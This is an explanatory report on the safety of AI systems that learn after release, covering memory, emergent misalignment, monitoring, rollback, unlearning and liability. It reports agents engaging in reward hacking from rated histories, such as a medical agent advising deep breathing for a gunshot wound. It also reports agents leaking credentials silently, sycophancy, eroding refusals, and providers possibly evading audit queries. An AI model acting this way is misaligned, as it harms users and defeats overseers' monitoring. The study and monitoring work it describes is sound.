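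Agents can also draw the wrong lesson from past success. Researchers wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and their ratings. In one, a medical agent whose reassuring answers had always been rated highly told a patient with a gunshot wound to try deep breathing. Leading models repeated the highly rated behaviour, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60% of cases, but never did so without the history. This is reward hacking without any training, because the model infers from the history what earns a good rating. The researchers designed the cases to induce this mistake, so the results show that models can make it, but not how often they would in ordinary work.

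In a simulation of 100 rounds of customer service, the agent behaved well until some time after round 50, when it refunded a customer who had no good claim and received a high rating. By round 60 its safety had dropped sharply. The size of the drop is uncertain because the researchers used only ten test questions at each check, but in their logs the agent adopted the rule that refunds bring high ratings.

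Instructing SE-Agent to treat its memories as reference only and to decide independently raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. It also reduced the share of unsafe choices in the cases with misleading histories from 71.8% to 51.4%. Both results were still far from the levels without memory.

Memory can cause harm even if no single entry is misleading. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied office assistants whose memories filled up with harmless routine work. They first ran an assistant on 1,867 emails from an employee of the energy company Enron, written in the years before its collapse. The assistant's safety violations piled up over time, but so did those of an assistant with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. A simple count of violations therefore could not separate the effect of memory from that of the more sensitive emails.

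They therefore kept the questions fixed and changed only the memory. They replayed the first 200 interactions, saved the resulting memory and asked the assistant 40 questions without letting it store them. They repeated this after 400 interactions, 600 and so on. They also asked the same model every question without memory. They counted a violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without it was safe, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory.

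In simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar, such violations generally became more frequent as the amount of stored material grew. Designs that searched the whole memory for related material reached violation rates of about 30% to 50%. The rate for a design that kept only recent exchanges stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%. Shuffling the order of interactions did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored material mattered more than the sequence.

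Summarising the original material introduced some errors. In one example, the memory held two emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another offering a colleague £25,000. The software condensed them into a severance range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

Most of these questions came from a set on which at least one design had already failed, so the percentages are not estimates of failure in everyday use. A random set of ordinary questions showed the same trend at lower rates.

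Al-Tawaha and colleagues found the same trend in OpenClaw and SecLaw, two coding agents that keep their memory in plain text files. Each agent had saved a note on how to perform a routine task, and following the note exposed passwords or similar credentials. The researchers kept the note unchanged and added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work around it. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents exposed the credentials more often as the memory grew, and no agent pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4 exposed them in two of the 20 test tasks on OpenClaw (10%) and six on SecLaw (30%), a difference of only four tasks.

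The researchers suggest that safety instructions have less influence when more text surrounds them, and that routine mentions of configuration files make credentials seem unremarkable. So a tester who examined each of CodeBot's saved notes separately could miss the danger.

Stored personal facts can also feed sycophancy. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored memories would lead 18 models to reinforce a user's biases, and found a median failure rate of 97%. The median was 53% on a separate test of whether models brought personal details into conversations where they didn't belong. Benchmarks collect difficult cases, though. In its own experience, OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect.

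*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a review of less visible safety risks, warns that studies of memory do not show how often the problems they find occur in deployed systems. It recommends keeping as little as possible in memory, and only what people can review and delete.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that language models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code then behaved badly in areas unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. This differs from forgetting because the models seemed to generalise from the faults in their training examples.

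In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of misalignment from narrow training varied across their test questions. Changing the training schedule produced no strong result in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. The model's internal activity on a test question, recorded before the narrow training, helped predict how badly the trained model would answer it.

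If the same holds for other kinds of training, a developer might be able to identify vulnerable behaviour before an update. But these experiments used narrow training sets that researchers had chosen. CodeBot would learn from a mixture of good and bad code, and it is unclear how much insecure code its users would have to accept before anything similar happened.

A harmless case at OpenAI shows more clearly how a trained habit can spread in a commercial model. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and similar creatures. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this alarming at the time, but the habit became much more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

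The cause was a reward meant to encourage playful language in "Nerdy", one of the personalities that users could select in ChatGPT. OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward scored replies that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than those that didn't. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so Nerdy replies mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often, on average, as other replies did.

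OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common in those replies during training, they increased by almost the same proportion in replies without the personality. OpenAI then used some of the model's output as examples for further training, which reinforced the pattern. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

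OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product, Codex, to curb the habit.

The case of the unwanted metaphor shows that a developer cannot assume a reward given in one setting will affect only that setting. If CodeBot's developer rewarded it for complying quickly with requests from verified security researchers, it might also comply more readily with requests from everyone else. An unwanted metaphor is far less serious than a lost refusal, though, and the case does not show that safety behaviour would spread or disappear in the same way.

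### Tools and workflows

An agent that writes its own tools can keep using a faulty one for a long time. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, and the second was similar but required more care with security. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack compressed files and later use it on a file from an untrusted source. Across eight leading models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average. In about half of those failures the tool itself was insecure, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

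The number of tools that nobody has checked grows over time, but these figures do not show that the agents became less safe, because a model that writes insecure code will also do so on its first attempt.

Agents were also very poor at recognising malicious code in external software. The best of six models refused to turn such software into a tool in only 7.28% of cases. When told to consider whether the project was safe, it refused in 69.0% of cases. Much of the failure seems to have come from not checking for malicious code, which an instruction can partly correct.

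In the workflow experiment, software called AFlow spent 20 rounds rearranging an agent's steps to improve its score on programming problems, without changing the underlying model. Afterwards the agent refused 5.6% of requests for malicious code, down from 36.3%, and produced harmful code in 83.1% of cases, up from 54.4%.

The new workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three answers and then chose between them. The choice tended to favour the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most dangerous. If each answer has a 54.4% chance of being harmful and the workflow always picks a harmful one when there is one, the chance of a harmful final answer rises to 1 − 0.456³, or about 91%. Adding a safety instruction to the final choice reduced the rate of harmful answers only to 77.5%.

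### Updates that preserve or improve safety

Further training does not always make a model less safe. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team led by Thomson Reuters retrained two open models for work in law, tax and journalism. The team calls this continual learning, but it planned the training in stages, so the models did not learn from use. It adjusted all the weights but tried to limit major changes, and used a set of inexpensive tests to check that the models kept their existing skills. The table shows each model's safety scores before and after the retraining.

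| Safety test | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 → 97.3 | 78.5 → 98.5 |
| Robustness | 66.7 → 60.3 | 48.7 → 56.3 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 → 93.4 | 89.2 → 89.1 |
| Average | 71.4 → 83.6 | 72.1 → 81.3 |

The large model's average score rose only because its political neutrality score improved. The average of its other two scores fell from 81.3 to about 76.9. The small model is better evidence that an update can improve safety, because its robustness rose and its adversarial score barely moved. These are the developer's own figures, and an outside tester might choose other measures.

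The same team also retrained the large model to change its values, producing a version called Snowdon. Snowdon became more politically neutral, at 85.3, but its robustness fell to 42.2 and its adversarial score to 78.8. Improving one kind of safety can therefore weaken another, and a developer that tracks only the behaviour it is trying to improve may not notice.

The training method may also matter. In the previous section, models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, retained old facts better than those trained with SDFT, but that test did not measure refusals. Absolute-Zero also trains models with rewards, and all four models in the table above became less safe, so reinforcement learning alone does not seem to protect safety behaviour.

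Another remedy is to train the model on safety again. After Absolute-Zero had reduced one model's HarmBench score from 64.0% to 59.5%, Shao and colleagues gave the model a short course of safety training. This raised the score to 62.75%, recovering about 72% of the loss, but required extra computing.

A developer could instead mix safety examples into every update, a form of replay. How well this works depends on the strength of the opposing pressure. In the earlier example, CodeBot complied 5% of the time at first, and each objection closed 1% of the remaining gap to 100%. Suppose the developer follows every objection with a safety example that cuts the compliance rate by 5% of its current value. The rate then levels off at about 16% instead of climbing towards 100%. To keep it at 5%, each safety example would have to cut it by about 16% of its current value.

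A developer can mix in safety examples only if it controls the training data, as Cursor does. Shao and colleagues point out that developers have much less control over what an agent learns from when the agent generates its own training tasks.

### How far the experiments apply to gradual learning

Many of these results come from a single round of training, whereas a system that learns from use would change in small steps over months. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat the goblin case and emergent misalignment as analogues for such a system, and consider similar failures plausible. They add that refusals can already weaken within a single long conversation, and that gradual learning creates more opportunities for failure.

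One-off experiments could exaggerate the danger. Betley and colleagues deliberately used insecure code, whereas ordinary users of a coding assistant also supply a great deal of good code. In the Absolute-Zero experiments, nobody stopped the training when safety started to fall, whereas Cursor tests each checkpoint before releasing it.

They could also understate it, because small losses may add up. Suppose a developer updates CodeBot every five hours, or 144 times in 30 days, and each update changes its refusal rate by 0.1 percentage points. If the changes go up and down at random, they mostly cancel out, and the typical change after a month is about 1.2 points. If they all go down, the refusal rate falls by 14.4 points.

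The direction of the changes therefore matters more than the size of any one of them. The steady decline under Absolute-Zero suggests that training for performance alone can weaken safety behaviour each time. Rewards based on approval could do the same, since users rarely approve of a refusal. The Thomson results suggest that a developer who trains and tests for safety can improve it on some measures instead.

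The evidence on memory applies more directly to products in use. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested OpenClaw with its normal memory files and commercial models from 2026, and the agent became less careful without any special training. However, the researchers filled those files with routine interactions they had prepared, so the results do not show how quickly the problem would develop as the agent's memory grows with a real customer's use.

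No experiment has tracked refusals while updating a general-purpose model's weights on data from real users. Cursor is well placed to run one because it already compares checkpoints several times a day, but its published results for Composer do not cover refusals.

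## Whether harmful changes can be caught and undone in time

Suppose CodeBot gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests, and an update doubles this to 0.2%. To notice, the developer must grade enough answers to tell a doubling from bad luck. If the developer already knows the old rate precisely, the number of answers needed is about

n = [z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ = 0.001 is the old rate and p₁ = 0.002 is the new one. Setting z_α to 1.645 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and setting z_β to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of catching a real doubling. The result is about 8,000 answers. The developer would expect about 8 harmful ones from the old version and 16 from the worse one, and would raise the alarm at about 13.

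Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, or 4.8 times a day. At that pace, CodeBot's developer would have to grade about 38,000 answers a day. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so even harmless updates would trigger one roughly every four days. The tests would also miss a fifth of real doublings. Cutting false alarms to one a year would require grading about 20,000 answers per update, or nearly 100,000 a day.

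People can't read that many answers, so another model would have to grade them, and its mistakes increase the number of answers needed. Suppose it catches every harmful answer but also marks 0.5% of the harmless ones as harmful. The measured rate of harmful answers then rises from about 0.6% to 0.7%, and detecting that rise takes about 39,000 answers per update, compared with 8,000 if the grader made no mistakes.

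Detecting a larger change takes far fewer answers. If the harmful rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, checking 300 answers gives the same 80% chance of catching the change, with an alarm set to trigger at the second harmful answer.

### A separate version for each user

These figures are for a single model that everyone shares. If a million programmers each have their own version of CodeBot, checking every version once for a doubling takes 8,000 answers per version, or 8 billion in total. Ordinary use would supply them too slowly, because a programmer who sends 50 requests a day takes more than five months to reach 8,000.

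The developer could instead pool answers from many versions, for example by grading eight answers from each of 1,000 programmers' versions. This would detect a rise in the average, but an average of 0.2% could mean that every version has become slightly worse, or that one version in 1,000 now complies with everything. The developer therefore has to record which version gave each answer.

A collapse in one version's refusals is easy to find by testing that version directly. If it complies with half of all malware requests, the chance that it refuses ten in a row is about one in 1,000. Sending ten such requests to each of a million versions takes 10 million answers, which is expensive but possible. But a small decline in refusals in one person's version will usually go unnoticed.

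### Reusing the same test requests

Reusing the same test requests for every update takes less work, but the results gradually become too favourable. Suppose the developer trains 20 candidate updates and tests each on the same 1,000 requests. Each candidate would answer 2% of all such requests harmfully, but they fail on different requests. A typical candidate gives 20 harmful answers in the test, but the one with the fewest will give only about 12. If the developer releases that candidate based on this test, it will report a harmful rate of about 1.2%, although the true rate is 2%.

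Repeated updates make this bias worse. Each new version starts from a checkpoint that passed partly by luck, and engineers who have seen which requests failed will adjust the training to fix them. The score on the 1,000 requests then improves faster than behaviour on everything else. A fresh set of 1,000 requests removes the bias, because nobody has used those requests to choose or adjust the model.

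The old set is still useful for showing exactly what an update has changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language model systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. It measures the drift between version t and the next as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

where g_t(x) is the kind of outcome that version t chooses for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If 12 of 1,000 outcomes change, D is 1.2%, and a reviewer can read those 12 cases to see whether the changes are improvements. But D stays at zero if CodeBot answers the same requests as before with worse code, so the developer must also grade the answers themselves.

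### Tests that run across many updates

Even with fresh requests, a 5% chance of a false alarm at each update means the chance of at least one passes 50% after 14 updates, or about three days. A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence across updates and limiting the chance of any false alarm over the whole time it runs.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds such tests on the likelihood ratio, a method from the 1940s. In the CodeBot example, the evidence starts at 1. Each harmful answer multiplies it by 0.002/0.001 = 2, and each harmless answer multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, slightly less than 1. The alarm goes off if the evidence reaches 1/0.05 = 20. If the harmful rate is still 0.1%, the multiplier averages 1, and the chance that the evidence ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks.

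The test needs about 8,600 answers on average to detect a doubling, but fewer than 600 if the rate has jumped to 1%. The developer does not have to decide beforehand how many answers to grade. But the multipliers are based on an assumed doubling, so the test would usually miss a rise to only 0.12%. The paper also describes an adaptive version that replaces the assumed new rate with an estimate from earlier answers.

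The simple version reacts slowly after a long quiet period. Over a day of 38,000 answers at the normal rate, the evidence typically shrinks to less than a hundred-thousandth of its earlier value. If the rate then doubles, making up that loss takes about another day. To fix this, the same paper adds changepoint detection, which in effect starts a new count at regular intervals and combines the counts without exceeding the overall limit on false alarms.

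A developer also needs to know whether its test scores still predict what happens to users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) examines rules for releasing some updates based on offline tests, without a trial on live users. It proposes measuring real outcomes for a sample of these updates and restoring the old version if the outcomes differ too much from the predictions. In the paper's simulation, this check raised a false alarm in 2.5% of runs, within the 5% limit on false alarms over its lifetime.

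The simulation also included a break in the link between test scores and outcomes. A monitor that covered only the updates tested in live trials detected the break in 1.7% of runs. A developer who trusts offline tests for most updates therefore has to check some of those same updates against real outcomes.

### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows how long a decline can last at a large laboratory. It describes three faults in the systems that run the company's Claude models. The faults were unrelated to learning, but they made answers worse without any new version.

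| Fault | Began | Requests affected | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long contexts | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fixed on 4 September, in place everywhere by 18 September |
| A wrong setting corrupted the output, for example with Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | No figure given | Rolled back on 2 September |
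| A compiler fault sometimes dropped the most probable token | 25 or 26 August | No figure given | Rolled back on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. The first fault lasted 30 days before the company began to deploy a fix. It became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to request routing sent more requests to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the company did not immediately connect them with the change.

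About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how noise can hide a fault like the first one. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of 1,000 test questions correctly, but only 40% of those sent to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the expected score falls by about 0.3 percentage points, but chance alone often moves the score by more than one point.

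Privacy rules also slowed the investigation by limiting engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. A workaround that Anthropic added in December 2024 for an earlier problem with missing tokens had also been hiding the compiler fault. Anthropic exposed the fault in August when it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause of the missing tokens.

Anthropic was already releasing changes to small "canary" groups first, but this did not prevent any of these problems. It has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

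### How outsiders detect unannounced changes

Customers can't see a provider's servers, so they must infer changes to a model from its answers. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that companies should run their own regression tests and treat a hosted model like any other outside software that may change. These tests measure what matters to the company running them, but they are expensive to run often, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to tell whether a model has changed at all.

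Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a standard statistical problem. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the provider, then counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. The distance between the two sources is

(average matches among trusted answers) + (average matches among the provider's answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two)

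If pairs from the same source match in 12 positions on average and pairs from different sources match in 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The auditor then shuffles the answers between the two groups many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 6 or more, the sources probably differ. To test for change over time, the auditor can use answers collected earlier from the same provider as the trusted answers.

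With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that a provider had compressed or watermarked a model. Gao and colleagues also applied it to 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider offers a model) that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave a different distribution of answers than Meta's published weights did. Each audit cost less than $1, but the expense would add up for a customer who checked every hour.

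*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a cheaper method that uses more of the information in each reply. Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and compare the average log probabilities over time. In tests on 290 altered versions of five small models, the method distinguished changed from unchanged models with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the method of Gao and colleagues. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year instead of $146.

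They then watched 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. This count is an estimate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many changes there were. Two of the providers the researchers contacted said they could not share details, and one added that it makes changes regularly. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on one large marketplace return the probabilities the method requires.

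In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts that leave the model almost evenly divided between two first tokens. Rounding differences on a busy server make its choice vary between runs, even with randomness turned off. A small change to the weights breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing.

Three samples of such a prompt will all give the same token by chance a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed, so the researchers combined five prompts. The method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, they counted only changes that lasted at least four days and found eight. The provider's changelog confirmed one, the replacement of a model with an entirely different one. About a fifth of the 131 endpoints they searched had no suitable prompt.

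Other methods aim to identify the kind of change or catch a provider that switches models for only some of its customers' requests.

| Method | Queries per check | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* | 800 short requests | All five kinds tested, four at the next check and one after 18 checks | None in the controlled trials |
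| Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* | Set by a pilot study | 85% on average, when a substitute answers 30% of requests | 1.7% |
| *API-TAIL* (2026) | 200 | 33% to 100%, when a substitute answers 10% of requests | At most 6.9% |

The change that took 18 checks was a small reduction in temperature. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for random numbers, because each model produces them in its own pattern. Their 85% figure applies only to pairs of models that differ enough for the test to work. Some other methods need more access. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) requires the auditor to run a genuine copy of the model, which rules out models whose weights are secret. *You've Changed* (2025) compares samples of text from different dates and suggests that developers share the cost through community observatories.

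A provider could try to recognise the test queries and use the original model only to answer those. Queries from log probability tracking would be easy to recognise because they consist of the letter "x", which users rarely send on its own. The provider would risk its reputation if anyone noticed.

All these methods can detect a change in behaviour, but not whether the behaviour has become more harmful. New hardware alone can trigger an alarm, as one provider confirmed to Leshin and colleagues after a machine failed. The methods suit models that providers have promised not to change. On a system like CodeBot, which learns every few hours, a detector sensitive to one step of training would go off after almost every update.

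Detecting a harmful change requires testing for harmful behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports a result from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same API name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. That name did not guarantee a fixed version, but behaviour can also change under a pinned name, which is meant to fix the version. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), one measured bias halved under a pinned name while a closely related one stayed exactly the same, so a single overall score could have missed the change.

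### NIST's work on monitoring

Official bodies have begun to describe the problem but have not settled how to monitor deployed systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which included a review of 87 papers and three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

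They divide monitoring into six kinds, which check whether the system still works as intended, runs consistently across its infrastructure, serves its human users well, resists attack and misuse, follows the rules that apply to it, and benefits people on a large scale. Claude's routing fault would come under the second kind, and a loss of refusals in CodeBot under the fourth. A company may assign these kinds to different teams, so a server fault that looks like a model fault may not be dealt with by any of them.

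The report catalogues problems and opinions and does not set a standard. It describes best practices and tested methods as still at an early stage. The difficulties it lists include detecting drift, keeping logs across many servers, and the lack of shared information about incidents. It leaves open questions such as who should monitor a system, how often, and how much of the work people should check themselves. It gives no official figure for how many answers a developer should grade after each update.

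### A staged release, step by step

A developer can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it to a few users first and restoring the old version automatically if results get worse.

The developer first saves everything that affects the current version's answers, including its weights, system prompt, filters, tools and stored notes. It then releases the update only if it passes tests on 1,000 fixed requests and 8,000 new ones, with separate limits for refusals of malware requests and for leaks of customers' data.

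If the update passes, it handles 5% of requests for the next five hours, or about 10,400 answers. A grading model checks them all and feeds the results into the sequential test. If the evidence reaches 20, software immediately sends those users back to the saved version, stops further learning and alerts an engineer. Otherwise the share rises to 25% and then 100%, and the grading model checks a sample of the answers.

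If the update doubles the harmful rate to 0.2%, it produces one extra harmful answer per 1,000 requests. Over the five hours of the 5% stage, that adds up to about 10 extra harmful answers, compared with about 208 if everyone had received the update. The sequential test would catch roughly 70% of doublings during this stage and most of the rest soon afterwards.

The rule for stopping a rollout must rely on a measure other than the one the training rewarded. OpenAI's sycophantic 2025 update had looked good in small trials because users liked the flattery. The first group of users must also be varied enough to reveal the fault. A random 5% of users on a given afternoon may include no attackers, so the developer should keep sending the new version its own test requests for malware.

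Releasing updates in stages conflicts with fast learning. Jackson and colleagues want Composer to learn from responses to its latest checkpoint, because learning from an older one makes training harder and increases the risk of pushing a behaviour too far. If three stages take 15 hours, CodeBot's developer must either update less often or run several versions at once, which leaves fewer users to reveal the faults in each version.

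Feedback may also become slower. Composer's users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours or less often. A stopping rule that depends on users' reactions would then have fewer reactions to use in each stage. Even with fast feedback, the rule would catch some harms too late, since a security flaw in CodeBot's code might stay hidden for months.

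### Undoing notes, add-ons and shared weights

Rollback restores an earlier version of the system but does not undo what the system has already done. Code that CodeBot wrote last week stays in customers' programs, and a leaked password is still exposed. How much the developer can repair inside the system depends on where the change is stored.

| What changed | How to undo it | What the developer loses | What may remain |
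|---|---|---|---|
| One stored note | Delete it | Only that note | Summaries and later notes based on it |
| One user's add-on | Delete it or restore an earlier copy | What that user has taught it since | The user's stored notes |
| Shared weights | Restore an earlier checkpoint | Everything learned since, for all users | Notes written by the bad version |
| One lesson in shared weights | Unlearning | Possibly some unrelated skills | Possibly the lesson itself |

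Deleting a note is simple if the software records where each note came from. Suppose CodeBot stores a false note that a programmer is allowed to see customers' data, and a nightly process merges it into a summary of her permissions. Deleting the original note leaves the false permission in the summary. To remove it, the developer needs a record of which notes went into each summary, or an earlier copy of the whole memory to restore.

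If the system learns about each user through a separate low-rank adaptation, removing that adaptation restores exactly the base model that evaluators tested. Harmful changes learned from one user also don't affect other users' versions.

Changes made by low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on to the model, are hard to detect from outside. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that their test had much more trouble detecting low-rank adaptation than ordinary fine-tuning. In one small model, low-rank adaptation moved the weights between 250 and 3,000 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did in the same number of training steps. The developer therefore has to check add-ons itself.

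Shared weights are the hardest to repair because later updates build on earlier ones. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 2, and each update moves it halfway to a target. A harmful update with a target of 6 moves it to 4, and a useful one with a target of 10 then moves it to 7. Subtracting the harmful update's change of 2 gives 5. Without the harmful update, the useful one would have moved the weight from 2 to 6. Subtraction fails even with one weight because the size of the useful update depends on where the weight was when it was applied.

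The reliable alternative is to return to the last good checkpoint and repeat the later training without the harmful data. CodeBot's developer would have to repeat about five updates if it found the problem within a day, and 144 if it found it after 30 days. It must also have kept the data for all of them. In his article for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model has learned in use. Such logs would help investigators find the harmful data, but would also keep users' code and conversations for longer, which some customers may refuse to allow.

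### Whether unlearning removes what a model learned

Unlearning methods are meant to remove the effects of particular training material from a model's weights without repeating the training. Ideally, the resulting model would behave as if it had never seen that material. A model that merely stops giving the unwanted answer might still contain what it learned, so a good test must include an attempt to recover it.

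In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied several methods to make models forget sets of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the others. The retraining could not have taught the models the other facts, but it recovered 88% of the accuracy they had before unlearning. The methods had mostly hidden facts from the models' original training rather than removed them. The results also suggested that facts learned in later fine-tuning are easier to remove, which would be better news for CodeBot. Unlearning methods have had two years to improve since then, so the 88% does not describe the newest ones.

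A change is also difficult to confine to one subject. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on programming data, and after only 42 training steps their test could usually detect a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. They point out that this may be a problem for unlearning. A developer who removes one lesson by adjusting shared weights may change other behaviour too, so has to run the full set of tests again.

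Most of this research concerns facts, but the harmful change in CodeBot may be a habit. If thousands of users have gradually taught it to give in when they object, it didn't learn the habit from any single fact or conversation. The developer can instead train CodeBot to refuse again, as Shao and colleagues did with a model whose safety had declined, but they recovered only about 72% of the lost safety on one test. Restoring an old checkpoint brings back the old refusals in full but erases everything CodeBot has learned since.

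## Who is responsible for behaviour learned after release

Restoring an old checkpoint does not compensate people the learned behaviour has already harmed. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives an example in which it is hard to say who should pay. A developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination before releasing a general-purpose model. A software company retrains the model as a tool for the insurance industry. After an insurance agent has used the tool for some time, it learns to discriminate illegally against some of his clients, although he never intended this.

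The discrimination could arise without anyone mentioning race. Suppose most residents of certain neighbourhoods belong to one ethnic minority, and the agent regularly raises the tool's quotes for clients there because he finds claims in those areas troublesome. The tool learns to do the same, so a client there now pays €750 for insurance that costs someone with the same record €600 elsewhere.

### The case for holding each party liable

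The agent is an obvious candidate because his corrections turned a model that did not discriminate into one that did. But he cannot inspect what the tool has learned, and he sees too few clients to notice a pattern. If the tool also began to refuse 15% of applicants from the minority and 10% of everyone else, a standard statistical test would need about 680 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An agent with 300 applicants a year would need more than four years to see that many, even if half came from each group.

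The software company knew it was selling to an industry with its own risks and regulations, and it can compare the versions that different agents use. In its defence, it did not build the underlying model or make the agent's corrections. The developer has the most expertise and made a model whose safeguards could weaken with use. But those safeguards worked at release, and the developer may never see the agent's version.

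The laboratories that build the leading models currently also know the most about them, which makes these laboratories a natural target for regulation. Wilf-Townsend argues that continual learning would separate control from expertise, because users who know little about AI could permanently change what a model does. It might then be harder to hold developers liable for outcomes they no longer fully control.

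How much control the software company loses depends partly on where the model runs. If the company keeps each agent's version on its own servers, it can test that version, reset it or stop it from learning. It can do much less if the version runs on the agent's computer. In either case, the agent influences what the tool learns, but the company decided that it should learn.

Cost is another reason to make the company responsible for mistakes of this kind. Suppose the company can test each agent's version automatically for €20 a year, while an agent would have to pay a consultant €2,000 for the same test. If the company is liable, it has a reason to run the cheaper test for every agent.

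The case against the user is much stronger if he deliberately trains the tool to break the law. Even then, suing him may achieve little if victims cannot identify him or he has no money. Wilf-Townsend leaves open how much the developer should pay in that case for supplying a tool that users could modify this way.

### Applying EU product liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. A person who suffers damage from a defective product can claim compensation without showing that the manufacturer was careless. Products now include software. The recitals, which explain how to read the articles, confirm in the pre-signature text, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), that the rules cover AI systems and software that customers use over the internet.

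However, the overcharged client probably cannot use the Directive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Under the recitals, discrimination or a purely financial loss does not create liability by itself. She would have to rely on other laws, such as national rules against discrimination. A separate AI Liability Directive was meant to fill gaps in the ordinary liability rules, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

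The Directive would apply if the example involved a different harm. Suppose the tool also tells clients when to have their gas boilers inspected. The agent keeps dismissing this advice in the same neighbourhoods because inspections delay his sales, and the tool learns to stop giving it there. A boiler then leaks carbon monoxide and injures a client.

She must show that the tool was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the public may reasonably expect. The court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The software company therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that it never expected the tool to drop the advice. But the ability to learn does not automatically make a product defective, so the court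 must still decide whether people may reasonably expect an insurance tool to give this advice.

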